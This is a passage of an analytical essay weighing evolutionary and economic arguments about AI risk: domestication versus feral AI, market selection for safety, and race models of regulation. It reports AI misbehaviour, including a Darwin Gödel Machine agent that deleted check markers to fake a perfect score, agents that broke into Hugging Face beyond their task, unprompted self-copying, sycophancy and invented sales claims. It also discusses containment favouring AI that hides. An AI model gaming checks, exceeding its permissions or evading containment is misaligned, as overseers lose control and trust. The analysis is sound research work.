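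The standard illustration of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a program by the ecologist Tom Ray in which small pieces of code copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how shorter programs spread first because they copied themselves faster. Then parasites appeared, which needed other programs to reproduce, followed by hyper-parasites and programs with a form of immunity. Cooperation evolved as well. Ray had not specified any of these behaviours, and none of the programs was intelligent. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry take this as evidence that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. They also cite rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the animals it infects.

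The two scenarios closely match domestication and blind selection, so the two camps disagree mainly about how near the ecosystem scenario is and how well breeding protects people in the meantime. Boudry replied in his essay, a version of which also appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then in a short commentary in *PNAS*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered him in July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

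### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that some current techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. One of their examples is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its language model stays fixed while the tools and procedures around the model change. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score on a coding benchmark and falls with the number of working offspring it has. The parent analyzes records of its own attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%.

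Boudry classes this as breeding, because people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce. Using a comparison that the AI model Claude gave him, he says the machine is to Tierra as a corn breeder is to a dish of bacteria under antibiotic pressure. The details support him, since the agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive, and they ran in isolated environments with time limits while the researchers monitored their changes.

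A side experiment is less reassuring about what breeding achieves. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in which the model wrote as if it had run a program when it had not. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided the fault, using a check that relied on special markers in its records of real tool use. After two modifications in its line of descent, one agent reached a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and the fault remained. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67.

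Higher scores improve an agent's chance of becoming a parent, so the cheating agent stood to leave more descendants than the honest one, other things being equal. The researchers discovered and reported the cheating, and found that such cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code. The case happened entirely under domestication, and nothing suggests that the agent had selfish goals. It therefore supports the view that deceptive traits can gain an advantage without selfishness coming first.

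Boudry is right about the system that Zhang and colleagues built, but their plans for it support Müller and colleagues' claim about the direction of research. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could modify the process that chooses parents, and that the tasks could evolve along with the agents. People would then no longer fix the selection criteria, even if they still owned the computers and could switch them off.

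### Many selectors with different aims

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, because its developer has published its trained parameters. A company might select for docility, but a social media platform might then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at evading filters. They think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

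Boudry replies that domestication usually involved many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without a plan, produced medieval crops and dog breeds. He argues that people's varied aims make AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type, just as dog breeds diverged. If a criminal breeds harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

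He also resists calling the results selfish. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug effect. Boudry and Friederich had already answered a similar point with the example of the cocker spaniel. They argued that saying spaniel genes trick people into copying them by producing floppy ears explains nothing beyond the fact that people like floppy ears.

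Boudry is right that having many selectors does not make selection blind. His point about diversity is weaker, because it holds only where the selectors want different things. Nearly everyone who runs an AI system pays for computing and so applies some pressure towards shorter answers, the pressure that ruined accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' market. In eight of the ten runs of that market, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. Having many selectors also means that a rule binding only the original developer leaves later selectors free to undo its effects.

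### Selecting for intelligence

People bred cattle for milk and maize for larger ears, and neither trait made the organism harder to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this closes "the very gap that enables human control". Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises the argument in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, saying that selection for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

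Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which programmers have selected for ability for decades. They now far outplay every grandmaster but have not become harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

His answer addresses motives, but much of the objection is about ability. A more capable system is harder to contain if it misbehaves for any reason, including a badly specified task. Chess programs are poor evidence on this point because they can only play chess. However, the claim that intelligence makes AI *more likely* to deceive does require a motive or a habit of deception, and more intelligence doesn't obviously produce one.

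Biologists have a formula for cases like this, in which selection on one trait drags another along. For small changes in one generation, it gives:

change in average controllability = V × (selection for controllability) + C × (selection for intelligence)

V is the heritable variance in controllability, or how much systems differ in it in ways they pass on. C is the heritable covariance between controllability and intelligence, which is negative if more intelligent systems tend to be less controllable. Boudry's chess example implies that C is about zero, while Müller and colleagues think it is negative. For example, if V is 1 and C is −0.5, controllability declines when developers select for it less than half as strongly as for intelligence. Neither side has measured C, and it may change as systems grow more capable.

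### Judging by outward behaviour

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to evaluate complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, or "phenotype". This makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to detect. They add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse.

Boudry grants that this is "probably true, and not without risk", but says that breeders always worked this way, shaping dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich had already conceded that opaque AI could return engineering to an earlier stage of trial and error, and that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when some potato varieties turned poisonous.

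Domestication shows that people can breed useful things without understanding them, but it is less reassuring about rare failures. Breeders could tolerate those because one bad potato harms few people. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without failing, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At just under that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail nearly 300 times a day.

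Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They argue that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, which the systems could use to gain further abilities, including replication. Boudry thinks the deception is only apparent, like a chatbot's declaration of love. In his view, AI systems have only narrow, programmed goals, and a language model would do nothing indefinitely if it received no requests.

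The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits this picture poorly but doesn't refute it. The agents were working in an evaluation set up by people, so they need not have had drives of their own, but they went far beyond what the task required. Boudry accepts that AI systems imitating deceptive people could be worrying enough. It may make little difference to a victim whether the deceiver had a stake in the outcome.

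### Going feral and imperfect containment

An animal goes feral when it escapes human control of its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich apply the term to AI systems that copy themselves without supervision. If the copies also vary, blind selection can begin, and Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fears about that case. They add that feral AI need not evolve blindly, since intelligent systems might plan their own successors. This is partly why they think natural selection will matter less and less on Earth. That possibility is little comfort, because AI systems that direct their own evolution have still escaped human control.

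Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare attempts to contain evolving AI with antibiotics. An antibiotic that kills most bacteria spares the resistant ones, which then multiply. Imperfect containment would similarly favour the AI systems best at evading it.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that a million copies of a program have escaped and that 100 of them are good at hiding. Each clean-up operation deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. After three operations, about one ordinary copy and a dozen hidden ones remain. Nearly every copy is gone, but almost all the survivors are hard to find. If they reproduce, most of the next population will inherit their ability to hide. False passers took over in the same way under the imperfect test in the Price equation example, so the comparison also applies to breeding.

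Boudry accepts the comparison and expects AI to go feral at some point, through an accident or malice, but he doubts that this would be catastrophic. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Docile AI systems could help people hunt the feral ones. In his view, only an AI that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond could threaten humanity's existence.

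These precedents are weaker than they look. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that most computer viruses do not mutate, so viruses offer limited evidence about replicators that evolve. A parasite cannot survive if it kills all its hosts, whereas AI systems might eventually manage without people, as in Lo and Zhao's later period. Boudry mentions in a footnote that early humans drove many large animals to extinction. He treats this as an exception because an intelligent species was competing with much less intelligent ones, but that is the kind of contest people worry about with AI. He answers that feral systems would also have to compete with benign AI, so his optimism depends on people keeping enough capable and loyal systems.

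AI could also adapt faster than most organisms. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares this with the way bacteria acquire resistance genes from unrelated lineages. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive, then find code for them and incorporate it. Boudry and Friederich had argued that such borrowing between lineages makes AI less Darwinian. Both descriptions can be right, because a process can become more dangerous by becoming less Darwinian.

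Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. They say this did not result from evolution but could allow the change to an ecosystem scenario. Their original paper had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for an immensely long time, while AI has only been domesticated. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant people knew how new diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry's objection still has some force, because copying alone gives an AI system none of the adaptations that a long struggle for survival produces. It is unknown how long an AI system would take to acquire them, and his biological comparison is a poor guide if AI systems can redesign themselves.

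### What both sides would forbid

Both sides accept that blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous, and that keeping control over selection, as breeders do, makes catastrophe less likely. Both support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which Boudry rejects as a general argument for regulation, though he still endorses the ban.

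Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would go further, and want centralised human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". They propose restricting replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material. *Robot Evolution* made a similar proposal for physical robots, which would reproduce only in a few central facilities equipped with a "kill switch". Such a facility could count the robots and test each one before release. Software is much harder to confine, since copying a published model takes only a download. Absolute control would therefore restrict open-weight models, whereas a ban on self-replicating agents could leave them available. Either rule would need a way to decide which systems it covers, and Rana and Singh (2026) propose measurable thresholds for this in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*.

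## What markets select for, and when buyers reward safety

Boudry and Friederich expect competition to make AI safer if buyers want safety and if strict rules and liability laws support them. Hendrycks thinks competition leaves developers too little room for caution. Both views depend on which firms survive in a market, which economists have argued about since 1950. Those economists mostly asked whether competition removes firms that earn less than they could, and rarely discussed safety. Their answers still apply to safety because markets select for profit, so safety spreads only where it is profitable.

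### Survival by profit

Firms can rarely foresee the results of their decisions, so it is odd to assume that they maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, suggested that economists could still predict which firms will prosper. Whether a firm survives or disappears depends on whether it makes a profit or a loss, whatever its owners intended. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, quotes Alchian's comparison of imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profits to natural selection.

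Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where people will still be driving. If the stations moved to another road, different travellers would get through, even though nobody had changed route. A safety rule with penalties could similarly change which developers grow, even if no developer changed its habits.

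In Alchian's account of selection, a firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors, so if every developer is careless, the survivors will be careless too. Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the players draw level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Likewise, if many developers take risks, some will have long, clean safety records by chance.

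### Why selection may miss the best firms

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, because firms that behave that way gain resources and the rest lose them. If he was right, competition would lead sellers to provide only as much safety as repays its cost to them.

Sidney Winter examined the claim in his dissertation, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, explains two of Winter's objections. Selection works only if firms follow stable rules, since a firm that does the right thing by accident this year may not repeat it next year. And different rules can lead to the same action under current conditions, so a firm with a crude rule of thumb can survive beside one that maximises profit. A developer with good emergency procedures and one with none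 may look equally successful until there is an emergency. If the procedures cost money, the unprepared developer does slightly better in the meantime.

Winter and Richard Nelson built a theory on this in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. In their account, firms mostly follow routines, which are established ways of setting prices, investing and doing research. Winter writes in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that large firms make everyday choices through standard procedures and local problem-solving rather than by calculating the best option each time. Profitable firms reinvest and grow, which spreads their routines.

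*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys when market selection favours the most profitable firms. Selection favours them in a model by Nelson and Winter where prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology. But when prices respond to the firms' growth, the ranking of firms by profitability can keep changing, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

A market also selects whole firms, so a poor safety routine can spread because it belongs to a firm with a good product, much as inaccuracy spread with short answers in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* applies the idea to firms. Tokumaru also reports Edith Penrose's 1952 objection to Alchian that firms try to change the conditions they face. AI developers do this when they lobby legislators or join standards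 committees.

Whether safety is profitable depends largely on three conditions. Buyers must recognise it, they must be the ones who would suffer the harm it prevents, and an unsafe seller must stay in business long enough to lose by being unsafe.

### When buyers cannot see quality

George Akerlof showed in 1970 that a market can collapse when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. His main example was used cars. Suppose that the quality of an AI product, q, is its safety for the buyer, and that products are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A seller accepts any price of at least q, and a buyer values the product at 1.5q. Every sale would benefit both sides, and if buyers could see q, every product would sell.

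If buyers cannot judge quality before buying, all products sell at one price, p, and sellers offer only products of quality up to p. The average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, less than the price. At a price of 0.8, for example, the average product is worth 0.6. If the price falls to 0.6, sellers with products of quality above 0.6 leave, and the average product is then worth only 0.45. The same happens at every price above zero, so nobody trades.

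A minimum quality standard, which bars products below a stated quality from sale, can revive the market. If the minimum is m and the price is p, the average quality on offer is (m + p)/2. Buyers will pay p as long as 0.75(m + p) is at least p, so the price can rise to 3m. With a minimum of one third, the price can reach 1, which is enough to bring in even the sellers of the best products.

| Minimum quality | Products that trade | Share of possible gains from trade |
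|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 32% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 | 64% |

The last column compares total gains with what buyers and sellers would gain if everyone could see quality. A minimum of one third does best here, and stricter minimums reduce the gains by banning products that people would willingly buy.

The rule depends on the test being accurate. Suppose the minimum is one third but the test wrongly passes a fifth of the products below it. Because buyers expect some bad products, the price cannot rise above two thirds, and the best third of products leave the market again.

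Sellers and buyers can sometimes solve the problem of hidden quality without a ban. Akerlof mentioned guarantees and brand names as remedies. In this example, a trustworthy safety label would do better than the minimum standard, because buyers could then knowingly choose cheap, low-quality products. Hidden quality is therefore a good argument for testing AI in a standard way and publishing the results. It is a weaker argument for keeping products off the market, unless buyers cannot understand the results.

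### Who sets the minimum

In 1979 Hayne Leland extended Akerlof's analysis to minimum standards such as professional licences. He found such standards most likely to help where buyers are sensitive to quality, demand falls little as prices rise, extra quality is cheap to provide and people place little value on low-quality versions. The last condition fits medical AI, where an unreliable system may be worse than none, better than it fits free chatbots, which many people find very useful despite their mistakes.

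Leland thought an industry that sets its own minimum quality might set it too low, but would more likely set it too high, because a strict minimum reduces the number of sellers and so raises the price. In the example above, if buyers bid the price up to the value of the average product, a stricter minimum also raises the price by raising average quality. When the minimum goes from one third to 0.6, the price rises from 1 to 1.2 and a seller with quality 0.8 gains 0.4 instead of 0.2, although the market as a whole loses. Large AI developers that can easily pass a demanding test might likewise favour one that excludes smaller competitors.

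This reasoning assumes that buyers suffer from bad quality. If the harm falls on other people, buyers will not pay more to avoid it, and the industry has much more reason to set the minimum standard too low.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Suppose a safeguard against misuse of an AI product costs $10 per customer. It saves the customer $4 in expected harm and saves strangers $30, perhaps because criminals could otherwise use the product to attack their computers. The safeguard is worth having, but an informed, self-interested customer will pay at most $4 for it. A seller that includes it and charges the full $10 loses customers to one that leaves it out. An accurate label doesn't help, because these customers already know which product is safer.

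Some people pay more to spare others from harm, as with free-range eggs, but a label protects strangers only to the extent that buyers will pay to protect them. Liability makes the seller pay for the harm instead. If courts could reliably charge the careless seller the extra $34, including the safeguard would be cheaper than leaving it out. A binding rule would prohibit selling the product without the safeguard.

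Liability can fail when victims cannot prove who harmed them, which is likely if an AI system spreads false information among millions of people. It also fails when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Suppose an accident that would cost $100 billion has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A developer worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, so it expects to pay only $500,000 a year. It would reject a safeguard that cost $2 million a year and prevented the accident entirely, even though the safeguard would avert $10 million a year in expected harm. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap if insurers could pay such a claim. Otherwise, preventing the accident requires a rule that applies before it happens.

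### Sellers with something to lose

Buyers can punish a careless firm only if the firm depends on their future business. Boudry and Friederich give the example of Pan Am, the American airline whose flight was bombed over Lockerbie in 1988. The bombing revealed serious security failures, and the costly legal settlements helped to bankrupt the company. The penalty came partly from the courts, so the case shows the effect of liability as well as competition.

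Bankruptcy is a weak deterrent against rare accidents. Suppose careless developers grow 2% a year faster than careful ones but face a 1% chance each year of an accident that destroys the company. After ten years, about 10% of them have failed, but each survivor is 22% larger relative to its careful rivals, so the careless group as a whole has gained about 10% on the careful group. The market would select against carelessness only if the yearly chance of ruin were about 2% or higher, regardless of how much the accidents harmed everyone else.

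But competition can favour some forms of caution. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends keep too little money in reserve, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. Firms that keep larger reserves are more likely to survive. This kind of prudence protects the public only from accidents that would also threaten the firm.

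Outside investment further weakens the link between profit and survival. Blume and Easley note that when investors have mistaken expectations, the fate of the firms they fund depends on the investors' own fate. An AI developer that raises large sums can operate for years without a profit, whether it spends on safety or neglects it.

### Whether markets choose good standards

Markets also select standards, and early luck can have lasting effects. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists had learned it and employers had bought the machines, even though the rival Dvorak layout was faster. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the result depends on the order of earlier events.

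W. Brian Arthur modeled the idea mathematically in 1989. In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 in value for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. The first user picks A, and so does everyone after, because B stays at 4 without users. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 34 with as many users. *Evolutionary Logics* describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison with a similar result, in which weaker strategies often survived because they had become established early.

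Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in 1990. They argued that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor, partly because August Dvorak, who owned the patent, had been involved in the tests. They also pointed out that the owner of a better technology can profit by subsidising its first users until it catches on. In their view, lock-in is a real failure only if people could have known at the time that a better and affordable choice existed.

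Their reply is fairly convincing for standards that benefit users, such as file formats, but less so for safety tests. Once every developer reports scores on the same benchmark, customers want those scores to compare systems, and a developer that switches to a better test can no longer be compared with the rest. A company might profit from promoting a test that better predicts whether a system will serve its customers, but nobody earns much from promoting one that better protects strangers. Still, governments can lock in a bad standard too, and a legal requirement is harder to abandon than a custom.

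### Training language models to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train language models to please an audience. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred and why.

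One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The results for text feedback include:

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Harmful content | Before | After |
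|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", a detail that was not in the product description. The models made such claims despite instructions to stay truthful. In 925 comparisons of Llama's sales pitches, real people also preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time.

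The size of the effect varies a lot. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, from about 17 posts to 49. El and Zou report a 14% rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches, but this amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. They ran the check three times, and in two runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

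El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education and income instead of by biography. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again rose on average, and misrepresentation in Llama's pitches rose more clearly, from 2.44% to 3.58%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So training for popularity can make models less honest, but how much depends on the model, the task and the audience.

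The audience in these experiments judged the messages without checking them against the facts. El and Zou accept that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the problem. The experiments therefore resemble Akerlof's market, where buyers cannot see quality, and their results apply less to a company whose customers test a system before paying for it.

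### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.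 OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update.

The company finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when users' ratings look good.

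The case counts against the claim that buyers' preferences will keep AI safe. The users who tried the update could observe its behaviour and were the people most likely to be harmed by it, yet they approved of it at first. But approval in a short trial was not the only pressure on OpenAI, which reversed the popular change within days, after monitoring that included users' feedback. The correction was quick because the fault was easy to see once many people used the model. A slower harm, such as growing emotional dependence, might be harder to notice.

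### Whether customers pay for alignment

Boudry thinks commercial pressure mostly moves AI in the right direction. He says companies, regulators and consumers all push for systems that are obedient, helpful and cooperative, sometimes "to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". He cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools.

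This is plausible, because a model that ignores instructions or invents results is also a poor product. It also fits Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, where accuracy rose sharply once wrong answers carried a fine. A company that uses AI to write its software comes close to meeting all three conditions, because it suffers much of the harm from bad code, can test the code and can change suppliers.

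But Rinehart's argument is about what developers have a reason to build, and doesn't show how much customers will pay for it. It also matters whom a model is aligned with, because customers have far more reason to pay for one that does what they want than for one that refuses to help them harm someone else. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's service, OpenAI rejected their election data on safety grounds, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. The election restriction protected voters from OpenAI's paying customers, but a competitor without one could take those customers unless it had to follow the same rule.

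## Models of AI races and what rules do in them

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when a rule removes the disadvantage of being more careful than a competitor and when it increases it.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to do safety work or skip it. If both do it, each earns 3. If both skip it, each earns 2, perhaps because accidents put customers off. If only one skips it, that developer reaches the market first and earns 4, while its rival earns 1.

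| A developer's choice | Earnings if the rival is safe | Earnings if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 1 |
| Unsafe, no rule | 4 | 2 |
| Unsafe, after a fine of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Without a rule, a developer earns 1 more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip the safety work and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both did it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With a fine of 1.5 for skipping the work, a developer earns 0.5 more by being safe, whatever its rival does. Both then do the safety work, so neither pays the fine and each earns 3.

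The fine also has to be likely enough. The expected fine is 1.5 times the probability that the regulator imposes it, so it outweighs the gain of 1 only if that probability is above two thirds. With a fine of 5, the probability would only need to be above 20%, provided the developer could pay.

If the rule covers only one developer, perhaps because the other works abroad, the outsider stays unsafe because that still earns it 1 more. The regulated developer stays safe because it earns 1 that way and only 0.5 after a fine. Compared with having no rule, the outsider's earnings rise from 2 to 4 and the regulated developer's fall from 2 to 1. The public faces one unsafe developer instead of two, which helps if each unsafe system is a separate hazard, but not if the main danger comes from whichever system wins the market, because an unsafe one still wins. A government could avoid this by charging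 the outsider more than 1 for access to domestic customers.

Developers can sometimes maintain safe practices without a regulator. If they expect to compete repeatedly, each can stay safe for as long as the other does. A developer that cheats then gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below one half. This arrangement fails when a developer expects to win permanently.

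### Rivals, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a permanent winner, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking.

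Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the team also runs a higher risk in the one case in n that it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. Gain and loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Teams therefore take more risks when they have more rivals or dislike them more. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

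| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. This is a problem for standard measures of AI capabilities, since developers could see from published scores how close the race is. In the model, however, nobody can use the scores for anything except racing. A regulator could use them to decide which systems need more safety work. If it imposed the same high level of safety on every team, the most capable team would still win and the risk of disaster would fall.

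### When a rule helps and when it costs too much

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams calculate their best choice. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used evolutionary game theory, which assumes only that players copy success. They imagined a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs, race and earn payoffs. Now and then a developer compares itself with another and may adopt its strategy, with probability

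1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. With β at 0.1, a developer has a 50% chance of copying another that earns the same, and about a 73% chance of copying one that earns 10 more. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The researchers then calculate the share of time the population spends in each strategy over the long run. Imitation takes the place of heredity in this model, as it does in Alchian's account of firms.

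In this race, each step of development brings in some income, and the first developer to finish wins a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost at every step. Unsafe ones work s times as fast (this is not Armstrong's s), but with probability p they suffer a disaster and lose everything they have earned. Some developers are always safe, some never are, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

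If the prize is close and far exceeds the income along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the probability that an unsafe developer loses the prize. Two safe developers win half a prize each. Two unsafe ones also win half each, s times as fast, but risk losing it. Safety is therefore better for the pair if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, so copying favours safety only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

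| Speed of unsafe development | Unsafe development is better for the pair if p is below | Developers choose safety without a rule if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 78% |
| 2 times | 50% | 83% |
| 4 times | 75% | 92% |

Between the two thresholds, developers cut corners even though they would all be better off being careful, so a rule helps. Above the higher threshold, developers choose safety on their own and a rule is unnecessary. Below the lower one, Han and colleagues say, a rule would suppress useful innovation. With more than two developers, the range where a rule helps grows and the range where developers choose safety on their own disappears, because somebody in a large group will probably cut corners and win.

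If the prize is far off, steady income matters more, so safe strategies dominate unless the risk is low. The chance of being caught then affects behaviour more than speed does. In some of these long races, less monitoring would be better in the model, because developers are more careful than their joint interests require.

These thresholds are far too high for public policy. The model treats a 33% chance of disaster as acceptable only because it leaves out gains and losses to everyone except the developers. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the racers share the harm, which didn't change the results for short races, but this version also leaves out harm to the public. If a disaster did nine times as much harm to the public as to the developer, the lower threshold for a speed of 1.5 would fall from 33% to about 3%. The warning about suppressing innovation therefore applies much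 better to low-risk products than to systems that could cause a catastrophe.

### Pledges with penalties

A regulator who doesn't know the speed or the risk cannot tell which range a race falls in. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a rule that works without this knowledge. In their model, two developers can agree before the race to act safely. A developer that agrees and then cheats suffers a penalty, but one that openly refuses to agree can take risks freely.

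In the model's main example, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. A punished cheat slows down to half the speed of a safe developer, and the rival who punishes it loses a little speed too. When the risk is low, most developers refuse to pledge, and they innovate quickly. When the risk is higher, developers who pledge and punish cheats take over. These developers abandon their own caution if a rival refuses to pledge, so refusing gives the rival no head start. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. Punishment by an outside institution gives similar results.

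Pledges of this kind solve the developers' problem but not the public's. If two developers both gain from a gamble that endangers other people, they can decline to pledge without penalty. The pledges also work only if they are mutual and someone enforces them.

### Making regulators do their job

In the models so far, the regulator enforces the rule without any incentive of its own. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds incentives for regulators. It models populations of users, developers and regulators, whose members copy the more successful members of their own population. A regulator receives funding when people use AI, whether or not it enforces the rules, and enforcement costs money. Lax regulators therefore always do better, however severe the penalty for developers.

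Developers comply only if the penalty, multiplied by the share of users who trust AI and by the share of regulators who enforce the rules, exceeds the cost of safety. In the numerical examples the penalty is 1.5 and safety costs 0.5, so the product of the two shares must exceed one third. If 60% of users trust AI and half of the regulators enforce the rules, the product is 30% and developers cut corners.

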